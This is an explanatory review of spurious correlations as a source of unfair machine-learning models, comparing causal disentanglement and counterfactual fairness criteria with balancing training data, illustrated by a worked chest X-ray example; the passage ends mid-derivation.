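# Spurious correlations as a source of unfair AI: causal disentanglement compared with balancing the data

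## Shortcuts, group attributes and the two remedies

A spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the right answer that holds in a machine-learning model's training data but does not reflect what makes the answer right. In other data it may weaken, vanish or reverse. For instance, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a model can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers call a feature that a model uses this way a shortcut feature. This becomes a fairness problem when the shortcut feature is a group attribute or reveals one. A group attribute is a characteristic on which people judge fairness, such as sex, race or age, and many papers call it a "sensitive" or "protected" attribute.

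*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". In its simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training data was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement but no better than chance on pictures that broke it, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Ordinary testing misses this fault because test data usually come from the same pool as the training data and contain the same correlations. The paper's fairness example is an Amazon hiring tool that was built from past human decisions and favoured men. Removing applicants' names from the résumés did not help, because the tool could still infer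 gender from the names of women's colleges.

That case rules out the simplest remedy, which is to delete the attribute from the input. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* likewise notes that dropping the race column is not enough when ZIP code correlates with race. Images have no such column to drop. A chest X-ray shows much of the patient's anatomy, including features that reveal sex.

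*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give a workable one in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They call a correlation spurious, however strong it is, if it links the answer to a feature that is not relevant to the task as people intend it. Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water). Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The definition depends on a human judgement of relevance. Someone who wanted to sort birds by habitat would call the background relevant and the beak spurious. People often dispute this judgement when the features are group attributes.

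### A worked example

Take 1,000 chest X-rays in which sex and disease go together.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Women | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The numbers are imaginary, but the set-up is close to what researchers use. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) use about 100,000 training radiographs. The task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the correlated attribute is the patient's sex.

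We can compare two rules for diagnosing these patients. The sex rule classifies every man as diseased and every woman as healthy. The sign rule uses the real sign of the disease and is right for 85% of patients in each of the four cells.

| | Sex rule | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy among men / women | 95% / 95% | 85% / 85% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 85% |
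| Share called diseased, men / women | 100% / 0% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| True positive rate, men / women | 100% / 0% | 85% / 85% |
| False positive rate, men / women | 100% / 0% | 15% / 15% |

The sex rule has the higher average accuracy, by ten points, but it misdiagnoses all 25 diseased women and all 25 healthy men. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, reveals these errors. Groups are usually defined by answer and attribute together, so the table has four. Splitting the patients by sex alone would not reveal the errors, since the sex rule is right for 95% of men and 95% of women.

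The remaining rows are for two common fairness measures. Let Y be the true answer, Ŷ the prediction and A the attribute. Demographic parity requires the model to give the positive answer equally often in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman). Equalized odds requires the same separately among the diseased and among the healthy, so both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. The sex rule fails both measures by the widest possible margin. The sign rule satisfies equalized odds exactly. It does not use sex, but it misses demographic parity by 63 points because the disease is more common among the men in this data than among the women. A perfect diagnostician would do worse on this measure, with a gap of 90 points.

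The sex rule also loses accuracy at hospitals where sex and disease are related differently. It is right half the time if disease is equally common in men and women, and only 5% of the time if the correlation reverses. The sign rule stays 85% accurate in both cases, provided the sign looks the same at those hospitals.

### Two faults under one name

Papers on fairness use the word "bias" for two problems, and Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, found persistent confusion between them in a review of 415 papers. One is unequal performance, as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes with one group than with another. The other is reliance on a group attribute, as when a loan system approves men more often because they are men. Unequal performance often comes from having too few examples of one group, while reliance on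 the attribute often comes from a correlation between the attribute and the answer in the training data. Li and colleagues cite work that is motivated by one problem but tries to fix the other.

They built two small artificial datasets to show that each fault can occur without the other. In the first, one group was rare in training and needed a different cut-off. The trained classifier ignored the attribute and gave the positive answer to a third of each group, but was right for 100% of one group and 65% of the other. In the second, the attribute matched the answer in 99% of training examples. On balanced test data, the classifier was about 86% accurate for both groups but gave the positive answer to 35.9% of one and 64.6% of the other.

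The two faults are less cleanly separated than those figures suggest. Li and colleagues define unequal performance as a difference on any performance measure, including true positive rate, and their published numbers for the second dataset imply true positive rates of roughly 72% and 100%. As with the sex rule, the faults are separate when performance is measured by accuracy but not when it is measured by error rates. Li and colleagues also define reliance more broadly than the word's ordinary meaning. They count any statistical dependence between predictions and the attribute, which makes their definition the same as demographic parity. The sign rule would therefore count as relying on sex, because prediction counts alone cannot distinguish real reliance from a difference in disease rates.

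### Why ordinary training uses the shortcut

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Of the two rules above, it selects the sex rule. A real network can combine both signals, though, and this might improve its predictions for patients in the small cells.

The best possible yes-or-no decision using both sex and the X-ray sign is the same as the decision using sex alone. Among the men in the table, the odds of disease are 19 to 1. The sign is missing in 15% of diseased patients and 85% of healthy ones, so for a man without the sign the odds fall to 19 × 15/85, or about 3.4 to 1, which still gives him a 77% chance of being ill. A woman with the sign has a 23% chance. The sign changes the estimated probability, but it would have to be more than 95% accurate to change the diagnosis.

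Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, distinguish this situation from a more puzzling one. When the shortcut adds information, as it does here, the optimal predictor for the training data depends on it, so a model that learns the shortcut is doing what it was trained to do. But in many tasks the true feature completely determines the answer. For example, hair colour in a photograph determines whether the person is blond, so the optimal predictor does not need the person's sex, yet trained models still use it.

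To find out why, Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input numbers each. One number, the true feature, gave the answer exactly. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the answer 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Many models fit the training data perfectly, and the standard method drifts towards the one that classifies every example by a given margin with the smallest weights. Relying on a large-scale shortcut and some memorised noise takes smaller weights than relying on the true feature.

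*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on data where most examples cluster around the shortcut. The feature that marks the large clusters is learned fastest and still has more influence on the output when training ends. This holds even when a penalty limits the margins, so a preference for large margins cannot be the whole cause of shortcut learning. When the clusters are tightly packed, however, their size no longer affects the final influence.

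How quickly a network learns a feature depends on more than how well the feature predicts the answer. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but was amplified, then compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it even though it was the worse predictor, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. (The linear result probably differs from that of Puli and colleagues because these models had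 no noise with which to memorise exceptions.) ResNet-18, a standard image network, also relied on the less predictive of two coloured shapes when that shape took up more of the picture. Backgrounds may therefore be highly available shortcuts, since they fill much of most pictures.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens during training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The answer depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, function), so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the answer in all but a small share ε of the examples. A two-layer network learns from these data by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a fresh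 batch of examples.

Early on, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the XOR signal both grow geometrically. Because the shortcut correlates with the answer by itself, it has a head start that is larger by a factor of about √d, and the output soon follows the third number alone. The network then gets the majority examples right by a wide margin, so they contribute very little to further training, and the adjustments that would have taught it the XOR signal shrink exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when exceptions are rare enough (ε far below 1/log d), accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions as d grows. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

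The outlook is better when exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, although the evidence here consists of simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In the simulations, the weight on the shortcut rose, overshot and fell back. Some neurons then learned the true signal while others continued to respond to the shortcut. In the calculation, the shortcut's influence settles where the network's confidence matches the shortcut's actual reliability. With 5% exceptions, that means odds of 19 to 1, the same as in the X-ray table. The true signal then grows at a rate of 2ε(1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/ε). This rate is about a third as high at 1% exceptions as at 5%, so the network still learns from rare exceptions, but slowly.

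The order of learning in photographs looks similar to that in the toy problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background mostly matches the type of bird, the part of the output driven by the background converges much faster than the part driven by the bird.

Neither changing the training method nor adding data reliably prevents a model from learning shortcuts. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with a telltale pixel added to each image. SGD learns features one after another in order of strength, whereas Muon, a newer and faster method, learns them all at once. SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when it was faint, but more when it was bright. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty,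 Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training set. The description's length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its errors on each of N examples. With few examples, a crude shortcut gives the shortest description. As N grows, a more complex and accurate feature begins to save more bits than it adds, and in their digit experiments networks did move from colour to shape. In a second setting, they moved on from shape to elaborate watermarks that were informative only in the training environments. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, so the account fits these data well, though the data were made to suit it. More data helps when the true feature is the best predictor available, but can hurt otherwise.

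### Reading a causal graph

Counts like those in the X-ray table show that sex and disease are correlated, but not why. A causal graph represents the causes, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Adding a rule for generating each variable from its causes turns the graph into a structural causal model.

Suppose the diseased patients in the table came mostly from a veterans' hospital and the healthy ones from a screening programme for women. The source of the image then has arrows to both sex and disease, which makes it a confounder, or common cause, of the two. Disease and sex each have an arrow to the image because both affect what the X-ray shows. Müller and Berens draw the same graph for their problem in general form.

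A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. The path sex ← source → disease carries an association because a patient's sex is a clue to the source, and the source is a clue to the disease. Looking only at patients from a single source blocks it. The path sex → image ← disease, where two arrows meet at the image, carries no association until one fixes the image. Fixing the image opens the path, because evidence against one possible cause of a shadow makes the other more likely. If a shadow could be breast tissue or fluid, learning that the patient is a man makes fluid more likely.

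If the disease really were far more common in men for biological reasons instead, the graph would have an arrow from sex to disease, but the table could contain exactly the same 1,000 patients. Counting patients could not distinguish the two situations, though a doctor might want a model to treat them differently.

It also matters whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. Diagnosis from an X-ray is an anti-causal task because the disease causes the image, so the model predicts a cause from its effect. Predicting how helpful readers will find a product review is a causal task because the text causes the rating. The causal direction affects what is likely to stay the same when the data change. For X-rays, this is how a given disease appears in a patient of a given sex, even if the mix of patients is new. For reviews, it is how readers respond to a given text.

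### The two remedies

Joint balancing resamples or reweights the training examples until attribute and answer are statistically independent. With the X-ray table, one could keep 25 images from each cell and discard the other 900, or keep every image and count each of the 50 rare ones 19 times. On the balanced data, the sex rule scores 50% and the sign rule still scores 85%, so ordinary training now favours the sign. Müller and Berens balance by drawing images from the rare cells repeatedly; other methods keep the sample unchanged and weight each example. The network and its training procedure can stay the same, but someone has to know or estimate the attribute of every training example.

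Disentanglement works on the model. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and makes its prediction from that. Müller and Berens describe a version in which the representation has two parts: z₁, from which one classifier predicts the disease, and z₂, from which another predicts sex. Training minimises the errors of both classifiers plus λ · D(z₁, z₂), where D measures the statistical dependence between the parts and λ sets how heavily dependence counts. Possible choices for D include mutual information and distance correlation, both of which are zero only when the parts are independent. The diagnosis comes from z₁ alone. The hope is that each part will correspond to one of the causal graph's arrows into the image, with the marks of disease in z₁ and the marks of sex in z₂. An adversarial variant keeps the representation whole and trains the network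 against a classifier that predicts sex from it. This is a form of fair representation learning, which means training a model so that nobody can recover the group attribute from its internal representation.

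## When reliance on a group attribute is unfair

Joint balancing and disentanglement both remove the link between an attribute and an answer, but neither can determine whether it should be removed. The counts in the X-ray table could reflect an accident of how the data were collected or a real difference between men and women. Both methods treat these cases the same way, so someone has to decide beforehand which case applies and, if the difference is real, whether the model may use it.

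### Differences worth keeping

Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and few people would want a diagnostic model to ignore that. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) reports that medical researchers consider it ethically acceptable to use race in prostate cancer screening, but does not endorse the practice.

A small calculation shows how deleting such information can do harm. Suppose that for physiological reasons a disease affects 20% of men and 2% of women, and that one sign of it appears in 85% of ill patients and 15% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. A man with the sign then has a 59% chance of being ill, and a woman with the sign has a 10% chance. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, a model that cannot use sex estimates both risks at 41%. If doctors order a biopsy whenever the estimated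 risk exceeds 50%, they biopsy nobody under this model, and so miss the 85% of ill men whom a model with access to sex would have identified. If the cut-off is 30%, they biopsy every woman with the sign, and nine in ten of these women are healthy. A representation that carries no information about sex leads to the same kind of error, and so does joint balancing, because it makes the disease equally common in men and women in the training data.

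Equalized odds would not reveal this problem. The model without access to sex satisfies it exactly, while the better model violates it.

### Reading a gap in performance

The better model is also less accurate for men than for women. It is right for 85% of men and 98% of women, and it calls every woman healthy. No model with the same information could do better for men, but an auditor who saw only those two figures might conclude that this one serves them badly.

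*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal graphs to describe how groups can differ. (A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each group.) In an anti-causal task, the disease may be more common in one group (label shift) or may look different there (presentation shift). In a causal task, the groups may differ in their inputs or in how inputs lead to outcomes. The paper shows that the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings.

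Their remedy is to reweight the whole population so that some variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest, then check whether the performance gap remains. In the example above, the right variable is the disease, but only for a model that does not use sex. For a model that predicts as well as possible within each group, it is the risk score. The right variable therefore depends on both the causal graph and the model. The check can also mislead, because a badly fitted model may pass it.

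In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved predictions of enrolment in public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of whether someone earned over $50,000. Group membership can therefore be informative for one task and almost redundant for another, even with data from the same survey.

Biased collection is harder to correct. If a patient's chance of entering the dataset depends on both sex and disease, as with the veterans' hospital and the screening programme, a model can be optimal on the collected data and still estimate risks wrongly in the intended population. Tests on the collected data cannot determine whether those estimates are wrong without assumptions about how patients were selected.

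### Counterfactual fairness

Causal definitions of fairness start from whether a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) quotes a US appeals court that described employment discrimination in these terms in 1996. The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which similar hiring rates hide the effect of a criminal conviction. A firm hires 5.95% of applicants who have a conviction and 5.15% of those who do not, but nearly all the convicted applicants are men, and the firm prefers men. If chance alone decided who had a conviction, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%.

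Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the question into a criterion. Let A be the group attribute, X the other things known about a person, and U the background factors that neither A nor X causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a, y and alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side describes the prediction for the person as they are, and the right side describes the prediction had their attribute been a′. To compute the right side, one infers U from what is known about the person, sets A to a′, and recalculates everything that A affects. This may include X, which would stay the same if one changed only A in the person's record.

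"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In the simplest linear version, the preference for red is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. If the insurer uses a regression on X alone, it charges members of the group more because they like red cars. A regression on both X and A learns X − A, which equals U, so the insurer charges everyone by their aggressiveness. The predictor therefore has to use race to be fair in this case. If the causal graph also had an arrow from X to Y, the regression on both variables would no longer be counterfactually fair.

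A predictor always passes if it uses only variables that A does not affect, but these are often scarce. For a survey of 21,790 US law students, Kusner and colleagues assumed that race and sex influence both entrance-test scores and earlier grades. They estimated the part of each score that race and sex did not explain, and used those remainders to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data. A model that left out only race and sex had an error of 0.894, but under the assumed causal model its predictions were still unfair with respect to race.

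The criterion is very strict. Kusner and colleagues point out that if race affects who defaults on a loan, even a perfect forecast of defaults is counterfactually unfair. They consider this a strength, since a group's higher default rate may itself result from discrimination. But a perfect diagnosis of breast cancer would also be unfair by this criterion, because many of the women with the disease would not have had it if they had been men.

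### Fair and unfair paths

Path-specific fairness avoids that verdict by letting people declare some causal paths from attribute to decision acceptable. It requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes only along the unfair paths. With one intermediate variable M, the average effect along the direct path is E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]. The first term is the average outcome if the decision-maker responded to attribute a while M kept the value it would have under a′.

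The standard illustration is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared when applicants were compared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place.

Suppose instead that the nine points came about in three ways. The figures below are invented, apart from the two totals. An applicant's chance of admission, in percentage points, is

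38 − 3 × (woman) − 20 × (competitive department) + 0.2 × (months of unbroken employment).

Half of the women and 30% of the men choose a competitive department, which puts women 4 points behind men on average. Women average 50 months of unbroken employment and men average 60, which puts women another 2 points behind. We assume that unbroken employment does not predict academic ability, so it is a proxy for sex. The remaining 3 points are the direct effect of sex.

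| Paths declared unfair | Unfair loss to women | Women's rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 35% |
| Direct | 3 points | 38% |
| Direct and employment | 5 points | 40% |
| Direct, employment and department | 9 points | 44% |

The admissions data are the same in every row. If all three paths are declared unfair, the criterion becomes counterfactual fairness, which in this example also equalises the admission rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treat the choice of department as fair, and so do Kusner and colleagues, reasoning that applicants control it. Someone who thinks schools and universities steer women away from the less crowded departments would choose the last row. Nabi and Shpitser say that whether a path is fair depends on the domain. In their example, a fitness test may be a fair path from gender to a hiring decision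 in construction but not in accounting.

Researchers also remove unfair effects in different ways. Nabi and Shpitser choose, from the models that keep the unfair effect within set limits, the one closest to the data. Chiappa and Gillam object that this method averages over every variable on an unfair path, which would in effect give all women the same employment record. They instead correct each record individually. A woman with 40 months of unbroken employment counts as having 50, and she keeps her advantage over a woman with 30.

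If the clinic treats the path from sex to disease as fair, the perfect diagnosis counts as fair. The model that put a man with the sign at 59% and a woman with the same sign at 10% still doesn't, because it uses sex directly as a risk factor. To accept that model, the clinic would also have to allow the direct path, which nearly everyone forbids in hiring.

### Doubts about the causal model

All these calculations assume that someone knows the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that its equations are in general "unfalsifiable", even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a minimal example with two models. In the first, a person's score is X = A + ε, and the personal factor ε is the same whatever the value of A. In the second,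 ε can differ for each value of A. Changing A moves everyone's score by the same amount in the first model but can change how people rank in the second. No experiment can distinguish the two models, because nobody can observe the same person under both values of A.

Kusner and colleagues answer that such causal models are provisional conjectures, and that one can require approximate fairness under several rival models at once. Nabi and Shpitser are more cautious. They would rather admit failure than apply an improper correction when the data and assumptions do not determine the unfair effect.

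Other critics doubt that the counterfactual makes sense. A causal graph treats sex and choice of department as separate variables, and assumes that one could change either while the rest of the graph stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a mistake about what sex is as a social category. The view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, much as the Pope's role is part of what Catholicism is. They say one cannot remove these meanings and still have a direct effect that counts as discrimination. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, but would not commit the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no such social meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagramming what makes up a category instead of what it causes.

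Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a similar problem about race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position built from history and power, one cannot change a person's race while holding the rest of their life fixed. Counterfactual fairness therefore seems to work only if race is a biological trait, a view they call scientifically outdated.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many narrower interventions, some of them feasible, such as randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because people disagree about what it means to perceive race. Still, randomising names gives a clear measure of how evaluators respond to a signal of race, even if it cannot show how an applicant's schooling would have differed if the applicant had been of another race. The objection therefore seems stronger against long paths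 through upbringing and career than against the direct path.

### Lotteries and parity

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, assume that the causal model is known and object to the results of applying the causal criteria above. They simulate 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation and scores. The college wants more graduates and a more diverse class. They prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that meets the criteria produces fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some other policy with the same number of places.

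In the simulation, the only counterfactually fair admissions policy is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance. Fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of that applicant's possible counterparts in the other group. For an applicant with the highest chance, the average can equal that maximum only if every counterpart has it too. If a counterpart can have any test score, everyone in the other group must therefore have the highest chance. The remaining applicants in the first group must match the other group's average, so they have the highest chance as well.

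The argument fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, because a college could then fairly use two cut-offs that far apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform shifts are rare in practice, but Kusner and colleagues assumed one in their additive model of the law students. Counterfactual fairness can therefore produce either a usable admissions policy or a lottery, depending on an assumption that no experiment can check.

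The broader result, that fair policies are worse for everyone, is less damaging to causal definitions in particular, because Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds. "Everyone" here means everyone who judges a policy by its graduates and its diversity, which leaves out people who object to the use of race in itself.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) question whether the causal model adds anything. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors that are independent of the attribute, so its predictions must be independent of the attribute too. Silva accepts this for the simplest causal graph, as in the red-car example, where the predictor satisfies demographic parity. But the claim does not hold in general, because a counterfactually fair predictor may use variables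 that correlate with the attribute as long as the attribute does not cause them.

The dispute is mainly about the converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background factor. The predictor then depends only on that factor, which makes it counterfactually fair by construction. Silva replies that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. For example, a predictor could score people by their standing within their own group, (X − μ_A)/σ_A, where X is a person's raw score and μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. This predictor satisfies demographic parity if the raw scores in each group follow a bell curve. It is counterfactually fair only if each person would have had the same standing in the other group, which cannot be determined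 from the data.

Rosenblatt and Witter are free to choose a convenient causal model, which makes the equivalence trivial, but the equivalence is false if the model has to describe the world. They also report that two simple methods, one of them the same standardisation within groups, beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, speed and the fairness measures they used. So a practitioner who already assumes uniform shifts may gain little from the more elaborate methods.

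### Equal treatment as a default

The opposite error is to treat every difference between groups as spurious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this error in language models in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* One test question is whether to try to raise the share of Black or white Americans among sewing machine operators. The expected answer is neither, because representation there is fairly balanced. For college teachers, it is Black Americans, because they are underrepresented. Earlier studies found that models do badly when the expected answer favours one group, and concluded that the models cannot recognise relevant differences.

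Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models can recognise situations that call for different treatment but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule. They had the model first classify the situation as one that calls for equal or for different treatment, and then answer the question. Across ten models and four datasets, this method gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations, compared with asking the model to review its answer for bias or giving it definitions of the two principles. For four of the models, they also switched off small sets of internal units. Switching off those associated with different treatment lowered the score on questions that call for it by 17% on average, and switching off those associated with equal treatment lowered the score on equal-treatment questions by 35%. This supports the idea that the models represent both principles internally.

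The main score covers only questions where different treatment is the expected answer, so a separate measure is needed to detect when a model favours one group where it should not. Supplying the correct classification in the first step sometimes failed to improve the final answer, or made it worse. Some of the "errors" are also positions in a political dispute, since many people oppose affirmative action even where a group is underrepresented.

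## Conditions under which balancing the data removes a shortcut

Suppose a clinic does not want its model to use the correlation between sex and disease. The simplest remedy is to balance the training data without changing the model. Whether this removes the shortcut depends on what the clinic balances and on the causal relations between the attribute (sex), the answer (disease) and the input.

### Class, group and joint balancing

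Class balancing gives each answer an equal share of the training data, and group balancing gives each value of the attribute an equal share. Neither helps with the X-ray table. Half of its patients are diseased and half are men, so it is already balanced in both senses, yet the sex rule is right for 95% of them.

Class balancing can even create an imbalance in another attribute. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, shown here with 400 patients. All 100 diseased patients are men, as are 100 of the 300 healthy ones, so men make up half of the total. Giving the diseased and healthy groups equal weight raises the men's share to two thirds.

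Group balancing can help when a model has too few examples of one group, but even then its effect varies. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none of them. A group's share affected accuracy more when the model's internal representations of people with the same diagnosis differed more between the two groups. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race therefore made little difference, while balancing by imaging view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points.

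Joint balancing, which makes answer and attribute independent, gives each example the weight

w(y, a) = P(Y = y) · P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a),

where Y is the answer and A the attribute (many papers write Z for A). The numerator is the share of the data that a cell would have if answer and attribute were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has.

| Cell of the X-ray table | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
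|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased men | 475 | 0.25 / 0.475 ≈ 0.53 | 250 |
| Healthy women | 475 | 0.25 / 0.475 ≈ 0.53 | 250 |
| Diseased women | 25 | 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 | 250 |
| Healthy men | 25 | 0.25 / 0.025 = 10 | 250 |

The odds of disease are now even for both men and women, so the sex rule scores only 50%. With these even odds, a patient with the sign has an 85% chance of being ill and a patient without it has a 15% chance, whatever their sex, so knowing a patient's sex doesn't improve a prediction based on the sign.

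The formula doesn't change the overall shares of answers and groups. If 10% of patients in the data have a disease, 10% still do after weighting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes cutting every cell to the size of the smallest, which also makes answer and attribute independent but raises the share of diseased patients to 50%. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of a rare disease unless someone corrects for this.

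With unlimited data, discarding, repeating and weighting images would be equivalent ways to balance the X-ray table. But a very large network can fit every training example perfectly, and *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) cites evidence that weighting is then ineffective. In a toy example from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), weighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment. Discarding examples worked without this precaution, but it would leave only 100 of the 1,000 X-ray images.

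The larger weight in the table is 19 times the smaller, which is also the ratio of diseased to healthy men. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, proposes a general rule that converts the strength of a correlation into such a ratio. Strength is α = P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0), and when both answers are equally common the equivalent imbalance is

r ≈ (1 + α) / (1 − α).

In the X-ray table, α is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so r is 1.9/0.1 = 19. The formula is exact only if the two shares add up to 100%, as 95% and 5% do. If men made up 60% of people with the disease and 10% of healthy people, the formula would give 3, but the true ratio would be 6.

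Mehta claims more broadly that a correlation and the equivalent imbalance reduce worst-group accuracy by about the same amount. The claim assumes yes-or-no answers, a smooth loss function, enough overlap between the inputs of the two problems, and an attribute that does not cause the answer. The reported evidence fits the claim poorly. One comparison pairs a correlation of 0.95 with an imbalance of 10 to 1, but the formula gives 39 to 1 for that correlation. Worst-group accuracy on a set of celebrity photographs differs from that on a set of census records by 24 points in one of the paper's tables and by 3.7 points in another.

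### What balancing can guarantee

A risk-invariant model has the same error however strongly the answer Y and the attribute A are correlated. Schrouff and colleagues define this over all populations that share the same P(Y) and P(X | Y, A), where X is the input, but differ in P(A | Y). In the X-ray case, the disease is equally common in all of these populations and looks the same in patients of a given sex. Only the mix of men and women among the diseased and the healthy changes. The model must also be accurate, because a model that calls everyone ill is risk-invariant too.

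The theory splits the input into three parts. The task-only part, X_T, is causally connected to the answer but not to the attribute. The attribute-only part, X_A, is causally connected to the attribute but not to the answer. The entangled part, X_E, is connected to both. In wildlife photographs, X_T could be the animal's shape, X_A the background, and X_E a fur colour that depends on both species and habitat. Nobody observes these parts separately, so the split helps with reasoning but cannot be computed from the pixels.

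Let Q be the jointly balanced data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training on Q approaches the prediction f(X) = E_Q[Y | X], the average answer among balanced examples with that input. Schrouff and colleagues prove that this predictor is risk-invariant and optimal if two conditions hold (their Proposition 4.2):

- X_T ⊥ A | Y in Q. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the signs of disease are unrelated to sex.
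- E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | X_T]. Once the model has the signs of disease, the rest of the image does not improve its prediction.

Both conditions concern the balanced data, but a corollary gives conditions that one can check, in principle, before balancing. Writing P for the original data and R for X_A and X_E together, it requires

R ⊥ {Y, X_T} | A and X_T ⊥ A | Y in P.

The first says that, among patients of the same sex, the sex-related parts of the image carry no information about the disease or its signs. Given these two conditions, the joint distribution after balancing is

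Q(Y, X_T, R) = Σ_a P(R | a) P(a) · P(X_T | Y) P(Y) = P(R) · P(X_T | Y) P(Y).

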